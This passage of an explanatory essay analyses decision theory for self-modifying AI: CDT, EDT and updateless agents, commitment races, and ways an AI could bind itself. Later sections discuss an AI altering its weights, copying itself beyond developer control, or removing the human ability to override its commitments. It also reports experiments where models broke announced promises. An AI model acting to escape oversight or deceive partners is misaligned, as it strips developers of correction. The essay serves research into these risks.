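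An EDT agent can see this before any message arrives, and would rewrite itself to refuse. After reading a message, it would not, because finding that it had made itself refuse would be evidence of a scandal. A successor built at *t*₀ would therefore refuse later messages but still pay if the original agent had already read one. Soares and Fallenstein say only that EDT has a similar instability for similar reasons. In these examples, a CDT agent keeps its old response to whatever it could no longer influence at *t*₀, while an EDT agent keeps its old response to whatever it already knew.

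This account of EDT is more open to dispute when a hidden cause affects both the agent's choice and its reward. In a problem Yudkowsky calls Newcomb's Soda, subjects are randomly given one of two sodas to drink. One gives them an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream and comes with a $1,000,000 prize. The other gives them an unconscious desire for vanilla, with no prize. Anyone who eats vanilla gets $1,000. Of the people who picked each flavour in the past, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

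Before drinking the soda, an agent using evidential decision theory (EDT) would bind itself to eat vanilla, which it values at $501,000, against $500,000 for chocolate. After drinking, it values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000, because its choice now seems to be evidence about the soda. So the agent would apparently rewrite itself sensibly before drinking but not after.

An EDT agent might avoid this mistake if it knew its own cravings, as in the Smoking Lesion problem, but Yudkowsky rules that out by making the desire unconscious. *Functional Decision Theory* argues that if everyone in the Smoking Lesion population followed EDT, nobody would smoke, so smoking could not be correlated with the lesion. An EDT agent should likewise ask whether past subjects in the soda experiment made decisions the way it does. If they didn't, their results may not apply to it, and it may have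 no mistake to preserve when it modifies itself. Casper argues that self-knowledge doesn't help in the blackmail case, where the link between paying and good news is perfect.

A causal decision theorist would instead say that an EDT agent makes a mistake when it takes one box after the contents are already fixed, and that its successor will keep making that mistake indefinitely.

### The case that nothing has gone wrong

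She would also deny that son of CDT is flawed. On Monday the agent can influence Wednesday's predictor but not last Saturday's, so it makes sense to treat them differently. Similarly, someone buying fire insurance on Monday has good reason to want cover for a fire on Wednesday but not for one that happened last Saturday.

The agent also doesn't change its mind about what it wants. As Yudkowsky presents this reply, a CDT agent always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000. It binds itself before the prediction to influence the predictor, which it can no longer do afterwards. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky quotes, adds that a two-boxer can wish she were the type who takes one box, because she wants the options that such people get. She can still think that taking the $1,000 is right for anyone who has the choice.

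*Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, a commentary on a book by the philosopher Arif Ahmed, traces the simplest argument for two-boxing to the general principle that an agent should not choose an act if it knows that some identifiable alternative would leave it better off. Son of CDT, the date-dependent successor, obeys this principle on old predictions. Ahmed argues that whatever supports this principle also supports a similar one for sequences of choices, which CDT appears to violate. A defender of son of CDT therefore has to explain why the principle should hold for single acts but not for sequences.

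Yudkowsky and Soares object to the claim that the agent would have been $1,000 better off with both boxes, because it requires imagining that the agent's choice changes while the prediction stays the same. They liken this to imagining that a working calculator gave a different answer to the same sum. Every decision theory has its own way of imagining alternatives, and its own recommendations come out best by that standard. They prefer to compare theories by how much their followers actually gain.

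Causal decision theorists need not adopt that measure, and Yudkowsky himself accepts that an agent may have good reason to abandon a sound rule. He imagines a superintelligence that will kill a parent's daughter unless the parent chooses between two boxes alphabetically. A parent who could rewrite herself should do so, but this is no criticism of her old way of thinking. He considers a problem a fair test only if the outcome depends on what the agent decides, not how it decides. Newcomb's problem meets this condition. A causal decision theorist can insist on a stricter condition, that the outcome depend only on acts the agent has already performed. On problems of that kind, CDT agents never wish they had a different rule.

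So whether the successor has locked in a flaw depends on which problems are fair, and the successor will not reconsider that question on its own. A developer who is unsure of the answer has a reason to keep such a system from rewriting itself. If CDT is right, preventing the rewrite has a drawback, since the system will do badly with future predictors. But the developer can allow the rewrite later, while a rewrite may be much harder to undo if the successor rejects every correction.

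### Whether the agent would leave room for revision

An agent about to rewrite itself could add a clause that lets its successor reconsider, in case its code contains bugs or it has misunderstood the situations it will face. But a broad clause, such as "change this rule whenever a change looks better", would undo the benefit of the rewrite. After Wednesday's prediction, taking both boxes may look better to the successor, and a predictor who foresees this will leave one of them empty.

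Suppose the clause has a probability *k* of leading the successor to take both boxes on Friday, and the predictor foresees the result 99% of the time. The agent then averages

(1 − *k*) × $990,000 + *k* × $11,000.

Each percentage point of *k* costs the agent $9,790. A clause with a 5% chance of misfiring therefore costs $48,950, and the agent should include it only if the power to fix other errors is worth more than that. The agent would therefore prefer a narrow clause that lets the successor repair bugs and update its estimate of a predictor's accuracy, but not reconsider a choice merely because the prediction has already been made.

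A clause that covered only old predictions would cost much less. Under CDT, the loss would be $1,000 if the successor later became convinced that it should take one box on Saturday's prediction. An agent certain of CDT would still leave the clause out because it sees no possible gain to offset that loss. In Retro Blackmail, it would have a stronger reason to leave it out, since it thinks a successor that could be persuaded to refuse might lose an extra $50 million.

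An agent with even slight doubts about CDT would judge the clause differently. According to Yudkowsky, Nozick suggested that people might weigh causal and evidential considerations together. On Saturday's prediction, CDT counts one-boxing as a loss of $1,000, while EDT counts it as a gain of $979,000. If an agent gives EDT a weight of *w* and CDT the rest, one-boxing comes out ahead when

*w* × $979,000 > (1 − *w*) × $1,000,

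which is true for any *w* above about 0.1%. With that much doubt, the agent has reason to let its successor take one box on old predictions, or at least to leave the question open. But it has to have the doubt at *t*₀. If it becomes less certain only after the rewrite, the clause that would have let it act on its doubts will not be there.

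## Committing to a prior: updateless agents and what they had not thought of

An agent that rewrites itself at *t*₀ makes every later decision with the causal model it had that day. If an agent instead becomes updateless, it keeps using its whole prior, including whatever it had overlooked or got wrong by then.

### One decision that settles many acts

An agent that will make 20 yes-or-no observations before acting could see any of 2²⁰ series, or just over a million. Becoming updateless settles what it will do after each of them. Once it has seen a series, the agent works out which act the best plan from its prior includes for that point, and does it, so it doesn't have to work out a million acts in advance. Becoming updateless is therefore like making many commitments at once. It would commit a driver in every game she will ever play, including games she has never heard of, whereas throwing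 out her steering wheel commits her in only one.

The standard illustration of updateless decision theory (UDT) is counterfactual mugging. In the version in Abram Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024), a reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid after tails. An agent that would pay averages 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and an agent that would refuse gets nothing. As with the transparent boxes, CDT and EDT agents would commit to paying before the toss but refuse once they see tails, while an updateless agent pays without having made a commitment.

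Updatelessness is attractive to an agent in a commitment race. Macé and colleagues argue that an updateless agent has an advantage over rivals who update, if those rivals know it is updateless, so early AI systems might hurry to adopt some version of updatelessness. Becoming updateless is a single change that covers threats nobody has made yet, and the agent doesn't need a separate bond or contract for each rival.

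But the change can freeze three things. One is the prior itself, such as a 2% chance that a rival is stubborn. Another is the list of possibilities, because an agent cannot assign a probability to something it has never conceived of. A board-game player who has never heard of a rule differs from one who has heard of it and doubts that it applies. The last is the agent's principles for setting priors, such as spreading probability evenly over the hypotheses or favouring simple ones. An agent with bad principles may think of every relevant possibility and still assign unreasonable probabilities.

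### The predictor who always dares

To show what can go wrong, Macé and colleagues add a second type of predictor to Alice's game of Chicken. The normal type still moves first and foresees her response, but the "crazy" type dares regardless of her policy. This label also covers predictors who dare by mistake or because they have misjudged her. A more realistic equivalent would be a bargaining opponent who has committed himself because of an idea of fairness that Alice has never considered.

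Alice sees the predictor's move but not whether he is normal or crazy. Let *p* be her prior probability that he is crazy. If her policy is always to dare, the normal predictor swerves and she gets 0, while the crazy one dares and she gets −10, so her expected payoff is −10*p*. If her policy is to yield whenever he dares, both types dare and she gets −1. She should therefore yield if *p* is above 1/10.

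Suppose *p* is 5%, so she commits to daring, which is worth −0.5. One time in 20, she meets a crazy predictor and sees him dare. She can work out that he is crazy, since a normal predictor would have swerved, but she drives into him anyway. By the updateless standard she has made no mistake, because she accepted this risk when she chose the policy.

Now suppose Alice chose her policy before she had thought of the crazy type. She thought always daring was certain to get her 0. Then the predictor dares, and she thinks of the crazy type for the first time.

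A closed-minded updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. If the predictor is crazy, a closed-minded Alice crashes and gets −10, a risk she never weighed. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she would have given the crazy type at the start if she had thought of it and reasoned well. If she spreads probability evenly, the answer is 1/2. Always daring would then have been worth −5, so she swerves and gets −1. She might improve her estimate by considering what kinds of evolution or training could have produced a crazy predictor.

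In this revision, open-minded Alice corrects only her prior and ignores the fact that the predictor has just dared, which an agent that updated on evidence would use. Open-mindedness protects her from risks she overlooked, but not from those she would have accepted knowingly. If she decides that the crazy type deserved a prior of just 5%, for example, she drives on and crashes.

Closed-mindedness can also leave an agent without instructions. If Alice plans to do something and then discovers that the rules make it impossible, her plan includes no alternative. Macé and colleagues suggest that she could follow the closest plan that is still possible, or be open-minded only in such cases.

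### Optimal or unexploitable

The normal predictor can take advantage of Alice's willingness to revise her prior. He foresees that if he dares, she will think of the crazy type, change her prior to 1/2 and swerve. So he dares and gets 0 instead of −1, while she gets −1 instead of 0.

Macé and colleagues therefore define two versions of open-minded updatelessness. An agent that follows the ex ante optimal version always switches to whichever available policy looks best from its revised starting point. An agent that follows the unexploitable version does the same unless switching would let a rival gain by making the agent aware of something. In that case, the agent keeps to a policy it found acceptable before the discovery, which here means daring.

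No agent can satisfy both aims in every game. When Alice has to decide, a car is coming at her, she has just realised that some drivers are crazy, and she can't tell a crazy predictor from a normal one. Daring is the only way to keep a normal predictor from profiting, but swerving is what looks best from a prior of 1/2.

In the example, Alice can choose only fixed responses. She might sometimes escape the conflict by randomizing, much as Yudkowsky's refuser does in the Ultimatum game. Suppose she dares just over 10% of the time once she is aware of the crazy type, and the normal predictor can foresee this probability but not the outcome of each case. He would lose slightly more than 1 on average by daring, so he swerves. Against the crazy type, her expected payoff is about 0.1 × −10 + 0.9 × −1 = −1.9.

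| Alice's response once she is aware | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average if *p* is 20% | Average if *p* is 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dares | 0 | −10 | −2 | −8 |
| Swerves | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dares just over 10% of the time | 0 | about −1.9 | about −0.38 | about −1.52 |

At 20%, randomising is better than either fixed response and gives the normal predictor nothing to exploit. Above about 53%, swerving is best and the conflict returns. The conflict also returns at lower percentages if the predictor can foresee the result of her randomising.

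Macé and colleagues prefer the ex ante optimal version. They think the other version puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation, and that an agent that accepts its revised prior has to accept that rivals will sometimes exploit it.

Refusing to consider new ideas is not a reliable defence against exploitation either. DiGiovanni imagines an agent who fears conflict and commits to accepting any offer above 20% before she has heard of Yudkowsky's policy of refusing unfair offers some of the time. If there is $10 to divide, a rival who knows about her commitment can offer her just over $2. Had she known about Yudkowsky's policy, she would have chosen it and had more bargaining power.

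### Rivals who decide what an agent discovers

Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness could restart the commitment race. A rival who knows that Alice revises her prior has a reason to commit to something outlandish. Once she hears about the commitment, she adds it to her list of possibilities, perhaps with a substantial probability. The best policy from her revised prior may then be to give the rival what he wants. Every rival can reason this way, so they race to make strange commitments before the others do. Kokotajlo asked why this is any less objectionable than ordinary exploitation, in which someone discovers that you give in to threats and then threatens you.

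Defenders of the proposal replied that an open-minded Alice does no worse than if she had been aware of everything from the start. If crazy predictors are common enough, a fully aware Alice would also have chosen to yield, and normal predictors would have exploited that too. Rivals gain only by telling her things she would have wanted to know when she made her plan. The proposal therefore removes one reason to commit in ignorance, since an agent can keep thinking of new possibilities and still have the policy it should have chosen.

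This answers the charge that open-mindedness makes Alice worse off, but it doesn't end the race, because fully aware agents can race too. If outlandish commitments work, more rivals will make them. That raises the share of rivals who really will dare regardless, and so raises the probability Alice should have assigned to meeting one. Once that probability passes 1/10, yielding is correct by her own standard, and the next rival has even more reason to commit.

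The reply also depends on Alice setting the probability well. It is hard for her to judge calmly how likely crazy drivers were in general while one seems to be driving at her. Kokotajlo found it plausible that a rival would have more trouble changing Alice's prior than her current beliefs. If she had already considered the rival's act possible, she has no reason to revise her prior. But Kokotajlo wanted someone to work out in detail how much of the problem this solves, and he was sure it would not solve all of it.

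### How much hindsight to allow

Open-minded agents ask what they should have committed to, and the answer depends on how much of their present knowledge they use. If Alice uses everything she knows, including that the predictor has dared, she will conclude that she should have committed to swerving, whatever her prior, so anyone who can predict her will dare. If she uses nothing she has learned since she made her plan, she is closed-minded. Macé and colleagues would let her use newly discovered possibilities, but not evidence about which possibility is true. They also want to extend the idea to newly discovered principles for setting priors.

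In practice these are hard to keep apart, because people often think of a possibility only when they see evidence for it. Under reverse Bayesianism, a popular rule for such cases, an agent that thinks of a new hypothesis keeps the ratios between the probabilities of its old ones. Suppose Alice thought there was a 75% chance that her opponent was a normal person and a 25% chance that it was a normal computer program. If she now gives the crazy type 20%, the other two fall to 60% and 20%. But the rule doesn't determine whether the crazy type should get 20% or 5%, and Alice needs to know that to decide whether to swerve. Macé and colleagues also cite philosophers who deny that the ratios should always stay the same. For example, realising that some opponents dare regardless might change Alice's view of how likely she was to be playing against a program.

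An agent that adds hypotheses as it goes can also lose some of the usual assurance that learning will lead it to the truth. Under suitable conditions, a standard Bayesian agent's predictions come to agree with those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide showed that this guarantee does not carry over to open-minded Bayesianism, the earlier theory by Wenmackers and Romeijn from which open-minded updatelessness takes its name. They proposed a different theory that keeps a version of the guarantee. Their result concerns belief rather than bargaining, but it shows that the way an agent adds hypotheses can affect whether it keeps such guarantees.

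### Soto's trade-off

In 2024, Soto argued against the idea that superintelligent systems will avoid these problems simply by being updateless. If an agent's actions depend on some information, it can respond well to whatever turns out to be true. But anyone who controls that information, or can predict how the agent will use it, gains some influence over those actions. Soto thinks every agent has to weigh this benefit against this risk for each thing it might learn.

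The trade-off applies to thinking as well as observing. Instead of flipping a coin, Omega could check whether the trillionth digit of π is even. An agent that has not calculated the digit would want to be the kind of agent that pays. Once it calculates the digit and finds that it has lost, paying seems pointless, so it has a reason not to calculate it. But knowing the digit might be useful elsewhere. Soto argues that an agent cannot avoid this trade-off by learning everything and then choosing which facts to act on. If that choice depends on all the facts, rivals can still influence it through them, and if it does not, the agent is just following its prior.

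Yudkowsky disagreed that an updateless agent is afraid of information. He argued that it never needs to stay ignorant, because it reacts to each discovery as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto accepted this and said that his trade-off is about whether an agent lets information affect its actions, not whether the agent learns the information. Agents with different priors will let different information affect their actions, and their policies may then clash.

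One participant in the discussion suggested that agents should update on the results of their own calculations but not on what they observe. Thinking would then never put them at a disadvantage, but they would lose out in games like the one about π. Soto doubted that all agents would give up the advantage of ignoring some calculations, even if they agreed on what counts as a calculation. He thought it possible but fairly unlikely that advanced systems would settle on this rule as a shared convention, because some of them might make commitments before their beliefs had time to converge.

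He is also unsure which kind of agent would do better in the long run. He compares updateless agents to gamblers who stake everything on the bet with the highest expected value. Suppose a bet pays back three times the stake half the time and nothing otherwise. A gambler who stakes all her money ten times in a row has an expected final wealth of 58 times her starting wealth, but she is ruined unless she wins all ten bets, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A gambler who stakes a quarter of her money each time and wins five of the ten bets ends up with 1.8 times her starting wealth. Agents that keep updating resemble the cautious gambler because they can back down when they turn out to be wrong, but they may lose most of their resources to rivals who exploit this.

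Greater intelligence might not make it easier for AI systems to coordinate. An AI system that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat a person, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself that has improved just as much. Soto thinks bargaining between superintelligent systems is like playing against the copy, because each gets better both at reaching agreement and at tricking the other. He thinks it is less than 50% likely that most of them would come to share the same high degree of updatelessness and therefore coordinate easily.

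### Demski's case for learning a better prior

Demski's defence of open-minded updatelessness starts from the same conflict between learning and keeping to a prior. Suppose the coin lands tails, the agent pays Omega $100, and Omega then asks for another $100 every week because of the same toss. Had the coin landed heads, the agent would have received $10,000 a week. An updateless agent calculates that the hundredth payment is as good a deal as the first. After 50 years, it has paid about $260,000 because of what it would have received if the coin had landed heads, though it has known all along that the coin landed tails.

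Some readers were happy to keep paying, and Demski later said that this example persuades only those who already share his unease. He considers another one stronger. Imagine that an agent's prior includes Lizard World, a place whose inhabitants greatly reward anyone whose policy is to refuse offers like Omega's. Suppose the reward is $5 million and the agent gives Lizard World a prior probability of *w*. Refusing Omega on Earth is better when

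*w* × $5,000,000 > (1 − *w*) × $4,950,

which is true for any *w* above about 0.1%. An agent that updated would soon see that it was on Earth and stop caring about lizards. For an updateless agent, *w* never falls, so it goes on making decisions on Earth to please them.

An agent could avoid this by starting with a narrow prior that leaves out Lizard World. But an agent that doesn't yet know what its world is like needs a broad prior to learn, and a broad prior will contain many strange worlds. One critic replied that for every world that rewards an act there may be another that punishes it, so their effects cancel out. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but he still expects that the effects would not cancel completely, and that an updateless agent with a broad prior would often be influenced more by imaginary worlds than by the one it is in.

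He argues that agents are usually uncertain about which prior they ought to have, though he doesn't conclude that they should update on everything. Suppose developers want an AI system to use the prior that people would endorse, and have narrowed it down to two candidates, one of which would lead to a catastrophe. If the system can find out which is right, the developers would want it to act on what it finds rather than permanently follow a plan based on 50–50 odds. People are also still working out which prior is correct, so they have the same reason not to lock in their own.

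*Geometric UDT*, which Demski published in November 2025, makes a concrete proposal. Suppose a system's developers think people value either puppies or rainbows, with equal probability, and the system can quickly find out which. Filling a universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows, while filling it with puppies is worth only 90 if people value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. An updateless system considers both possible worlds when it chooses its policy.

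| Policy | Value if people care only about their own world | Value if they care equally about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people turn out to value | 95 | 95 |

In the middle column, the updateless system does what its developers hoped. In the last column, puppy-lovers want puppies even in the world where people love rainbows, and rainbow-lovers likewise want rainbows in every world. The best policy as judged from the prior is then to make rainbows, so the system makes them even after it learns that people love puppies.

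Demski would treat the two hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they fail to agree, the system does what an ordinary updating agent would do, and it departs from this only for trades that benefit both. It picks the trade that maximises the product of their gains, which is the Nash bargaining solution. In the example, more rainbows always means fewer puppies, so there is nothing to trade, and the system makes whatever people turn out to value. This scores 95 instead of 100 by the original prior, but neither hypothesis does worse than it would under ordinary learning.

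One commenter thought the updateless answer was right, because if people care equally about both worlds, the system should make whichever thing takes fewer resources. Demski answered that the 50–50 odds express doubt about what people value, and that always making rainbows would be an avoidable catastrophe if they love puppies. He also points out another weakness in his own proposal. If the prior contains two hypotheses that assign exactly opposite values to outcomes, no change can be a gain under both. The product of gains is then zero even for a change that is a gain under every other hypothesis and a loss under none, so the rule gives the system no reason to make it. Demski expects that priors produced by machine learning will often contain such pairs.

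This work is still at an early stage. Demski's index of posts on open-minded updatelessness, which he last edited in May 2026, has three entries, and *Geometric UDT* is the most recent.

### Whether an open mind would stay open

Demski suspected in 2024 that an updateless agent with a broad prior would notice its own difficulty with learning and rewrite itself. He knew of no theorem that showed otherwise. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results about when agents keep their properties over time under several versions of updateless decision theory.

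Demski expects any such result to need assumptions. He has considered assuming that an agent's later choice gives the same evidence about other agents as its earlier decision to program that choice. A commenter doubted that this usually holds. When a person decides how to program an AI system, her decision is probably evidence mostly about what other people will do. When the system itself faces the choice a thousand years later, its decision is evidence mostly about other advanced systems. The person and the system might therefore prefer different policies.

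An open-minded agent might also choose to close its mind. Macé and colleagues think it would need at least one of three reasons to do so. Continually revising its policy might take too much computing power. It might fear that staying open would lead it to new beliefs or preferences that it does not want. Or other agents might respond better if its mind is closed, for instance because a fixed policy is easier to simulate, which makes its commitment more convincing. An agent in a commitment race is likely to have this last reason, and it may give up the power to reconsider before it discovers what it had overlooked.

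An agent can lock in a view even while trying to stay open to new ones. In 2025, DiGiovanni described an AI system that commits to doing whatever a maximally wise version of itself would have wanted at the start. It defines "wise" as having its current hypotheses, principles for setting priors and view of what kinds of things exist. Later it stops fully accepting Bayesianism, the view that a rational agent gives every hypothesis a definite probability and revises it by a fixed rule, and no longer thinks in terms of priors at all. But its commitment still requires it to find the best policy according to a prior, so it has unintentionally locked itself into Bayesianism.

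Alice could have the same problem. Suppose she comes to believe that the evidence supports only a range for the probability of the crazy type, from 5% to 40%. Always daring is then worth between −0.5 and −4, and yielding is worth −1, so she can't choose between them from the range alone. If her commitment requires a single value of *p*, she has to pick one that she no longer believes in.

DiGiovanni thinks an agent should also be free to make any change that its wisest self would endorse, including changes to its standards for good philosophy. He calls this really open-minded updatelessness, but nobody has specified it well enough for an agent to follow. An agent could leave "wise" undefined and work out the meaning later, but its rivals would then have trouble predicting what it will do. Alice's policy of daring, for example, helps her only if the predictor foresees it and swerves.

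## What can bind an AI system, and for how long

In the game of Chicken, we simply assume that Alice can commit to daring. A real AI system would need a way to bind itself that kept working even after the system, or someone with power over it, wanted the commitment to end. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) noted that agents with commitment powers were not yet widespread. In principle, though, a system could be bound in at least five ways.

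| Means of binding | Who can undo it | Cost of undoing it | Available to current systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering its own code or weights | Anyone who has an earlier copy and controls the computers | Low while a copy survives | Notes and settings, yes; weights, only with access that a developer grants |
| Handing the decision to a program or contract | Whoever runs the program or enforces the contract | Anything from a keystroke to a forfeited bond | Yes, if someone supplies the device |
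| Staking a reputation | The system itself | Lost trust, unless it can take a new identity | Only weakly |
| A developer training a stance in | The developer, or anyone else with the weights | A training run, once somebody has noticed the problem | Developers can do it |
| Shaping a successor's training | The developer | Retraining or replacing the successor | Partly, through code and training data |

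A commitment must bind an AI system to cause lock-in, but others don't have to believe it. A system could bind itself to a decision rule to influence its rivals, fail to convince any of them, and still be unable to change the rule.

### Altering the code

In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo expects AI systems to bind themselves more firmly than people do, partly because an AI system can "just alter the code". He had once resolved to be updateless himself, and was later glad that he had no way to make the resolution binding.

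How firmly an AI system can bind itself depends on what it changes. Many AI agents keep a file of notes that they read at the start of each task. An agent can write "never pay ransoms" in that file today and delete the line tomorrow. Changing its weights would bind it more firmly, because the new disposition could affect all its later thinking, including about whether to change back. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed while it runs, and its developer usually keeps the file that contains them. To change its weights, the model would need access to that file and enough computing power to retrain itself. A developer that used an agent for AI research might give it both. Even then, the old weights would remain in storage unless the agent found and deleted every copy.

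One reader of Kokotajlo's post made the similar objection that a driver may throw out her steering wheel while a friend waits to fit a new one at the last minute. Inspecting her car wouldn't reveal this, just as inspecting an AI system's code wouldn't reveal whether someone outside can restore an option the system removed. If the system runs on a company's servers, the developer can intervene by loading a backup, shutting the system down, or blocking a payment that the system has bound itself to make.

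This is a good reply as long as outsiders keep these powers and use them in time. A backup doesn't help against a system that has copied itself to computers the developer doesn't control, or one that carries out its threat within a second of a rival's refusal.

Altering code is also a poor way to convince anyone, although *The Commitment Races problem* suggests that credibility, too, would be much easier for AI systems. *Conditional Recall* (2025) lists several obstacles for agents that commit by showing each other their source code. The other side may be unable to inspect all of it, and the owner may modify it afterwards. Hammond and colleagues add that reading each other's code has yet to find practical applications. A rival could instead run a copy of the system many times to observe its behavior, but it would still have to know that the copy matched the system it would face.

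### Why a system might want nobody able to intervene

The friend with the spare wheel protects the driver from her own mistake, but if the other driver knows about the friend, he has less reason to swerve. Hammond and colleagues describe the same tension in AI. A commitment may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene, so anyone who wants credible commitments has a reason to delegate them to AI agents and remove the people who could cancel them.

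The payoffs in Chicken give some idea of how strong this incentive is. Let *r* be the other driver's probability that the friend will fit the new wheel in time. If he dares, he crashes with probability 1 − *r* and loses 10, and otherwise she swerves and he loses nothing. If he swerves, he loses 1. He therefore dares only if 10(1 − *r*) is less than 1, which means that *r* has to be above 90%. In general, if a crash costs him *c* and yielding costs him *y*, her commitment works as long as

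*r* < 1 − *y*/*c*.

| Cost of a crash to the rival | Commitment works if he puts the chance of rescue below |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |

So a commitment can survive a good deal of human control. If *r* is 89%, the other driver still swerves. If he is the type who dares regardless, the friend usually saves her, so she averages about −2 instead of −10. An unreliable rescuer has much the same effect as Alice's policy of daring just over 10% of the time.

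If a driver's rival puts *r* at 95%, she gains by reducing it to just under 90%, but reducing it to zero gains her nothing more from that rival. In practice she may not know his estimate, and then she has a reason to reduce *r* further to be safe. People also try hardest to intervene when the consequences would be worst. A threat to inflict a loss of 100 on a rival works at any *r* below 99%, but if carrying it out would be catastrophic, he may well be 99.5% sure that somebody would stop it. For the worst threats, the incentive to get rid of the rescuer could therefore be as strong as Hammond and colleagues fear.

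Since only the rival's belief matters for deterrence, a developer could also hide its power to intervene. It would then have both the deterrent and the means to call it off, at least until a rival discovered or suspected that power.

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union deliberately gave up some human control over nuclear launches by developing Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", an automated system meant to guarantee a launch if the country's leaders were incapacitated. Hammond and colleagues use it to illustrate a commitment that deters because it is largely irrevocable, and that leaves little chance to override it once it is triggered.

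People who have the power to override an AI system may not use it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it, but they trusted the system. If operators usually defer to the machine, a rival has good reason to expect it to carry out a threatened action, and the people responsible for correcting a mistaken commitment are unlikely to do so.

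Some reasons for excluding people are benign. An AI system that could commit to erasing private information would be more trustworthy than a person, who can't forget at will and might talk later. But that commitment is less valuable if an engineer can recover the data. Criminals also benefit from reliable commitments, because ransomware works better when victims are sure that paying will restore their files.

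### Programs and contracts

An AI system can commit itself without changing its own code by handing the decision to something outside it, such as a contract, an escrow account or a fixed program. Who can undo the commitment then depends on who runs that outside mechanism. Researchers have tested several such arrangements on AI agents.

*Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (Zhu, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) describes reinforcement learning agents that can commit to joint plans. In each round, every agent proposes an action for itself, sees the others' proposals, and decides whether to commit to the joint plan. The software enforces the plan if all of them commit; otherwise, they all choose freely. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, this makes mutual cooperation an equilibrium that is better for both players than mutual defection. Across a range of such dilemmas, these agents earned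 more than agents trained with several other methods, often by forming agreements that benefited everyone.

Language models also respond to devices like these. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in the Prisoner's Dilemma and three similar games. Without any device, all six models defected throughout. The paper then tested four ways of supporting cooperation: repeating the game with the same partner, showing each player its new partner's record, letting players delegate to a mediator, and letting them sign contracts.

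A contract in their experiments moves payoffs between the players depending on what they do. Their Prisoner's Dilemma has the same payoffs as Soares and Fallenstein's: 2 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 3 for a lone defector and 0 for the other player. Suppose both sign a contract under which a lone defector gives the other 1.5. Each player then does better by cooperating, whatever the other does. Cooperating brings 2 rather than 1.5 if the other cooperates, and 1.5 rather than 1 if the other defects.

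A mediator can achieve something similar without payments. It could announce that it will cooperate on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defect on behalf of a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other gets 2 by delegating too and at most 1 by playing directly.

The researchers prove that all four methods can in theory sustain any outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game. In practice, contracts and mediators worked best, and cooperation from repeated play fell drastically once partners varied. Cooperation became more common when the researchers simulated a population in which the more successful models spread. The models usually gave self-interest as at least part of the reason for their choices.

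These results show that AI agents can make good use of a commitment device when somebody provides one. They provide less evidence about commitment races. The agents did not build the devices, and the software that ran the game enforced every agreement. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, an agent cannot bind itself unless the others agree, whereas a driver can throw out her steering wheel without anyone's agreement. The experiments were also not designed to test whether models would commit too early, or which decision theory they follow. A CDT agent and an EDT agent would both sign the contract above, because it makes cooperation the better choice for either of them.

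Outside the laboratory, someone has to write and enforce the contract. *Conditional Recall* notes that legal contracts are incomplete and expensive to enforce, and that the people who run a mechanism may have interests of their own. For example, an auctioneer who can exploit what bidders reveal may need a commitment device himself before bidders can rely on the rules. A self-executing contract on a public blockchain is closer to permanent, since no single party can change it unless its code allows that. But it controls only the assets placed in it, so an AI system can still back down and lose its deposit.

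A fixed commitment can also harm whoever made it, even if it was meant to be generous. Hammond and colleagues mention the restaurant chain Red Lobster, whose "Endless Shrimp" offer some people blamed for its bankruptcy. Customers adapted to the offer in a way the company had not planned for. Red Lobster could at least have ended the offer, but an AI system that had made its policy irrevocable could not change it.

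### A system's word

A system with no commitment device could announce what it will do and rely on its reputation. It could still back out, so the announcement binds it only as far as it cares about being believed in future.

AI agents are poorly placed to build this kind of trust. Hammond and colleagues point out that their owners can deploy them remotely and easily create or destroy them, so an agent with a bad record could reappear under a new name. Unique identifiers and monitoring would make reputations more useful. They might also let an agent become known for carrying out threats, although it would have to accept any harm to itself from doing so and escape punishment. According to *Conditional Recall*, reputation also requires patient players and accurate monitoring, and it can prolong bargaining that everyone would benefit from ending.

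*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how often current models do what they say they will do. Groups of five agents played six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, announced an action to the others, and then chose what to do after hearing all the announcements. Only the other agents' reactions could penalise an agent for departing from its announcement. The table shows how often each model did so when it played only with copies of itself.

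| Model | Game with the fewest broken announcements | Game with the most |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0%, Weakest Link | 61.9%, Volunteer's Dilemma |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3%, Weakest Link | 96.7%, Diner's Dilemma |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2%, Tragedy of the Commons | 98.6%, El Farol Bar |

In Weakest Link, everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so an agent gains little by misleading the others. In the Diner's Dilemma, the group splits the bill equally, which tempts each diner to order an expensive meal. Models broke promises far more often in some games than in others, so a rival could not infer that a model that kept its promises in one game would keep them in the next.

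Where models broke their announcements most often, they had already written more than 90% of those breaks into their private plans. GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma was an exception, having planned only 4.5% of its breaks. Shi and colleagues caution that the written plan may not reflect how the model reached its decision.

Agents sometimes broke their announcements without exploiting others. In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama broke 98.4% of its announcements by saying it would order the expensive meal and then ordering the cheap one. Its groups earned almost the maximum of 3 per agent. GPT-5.2 broke its announcements almost as often, but it ordered the expensive meal and earned only 2.

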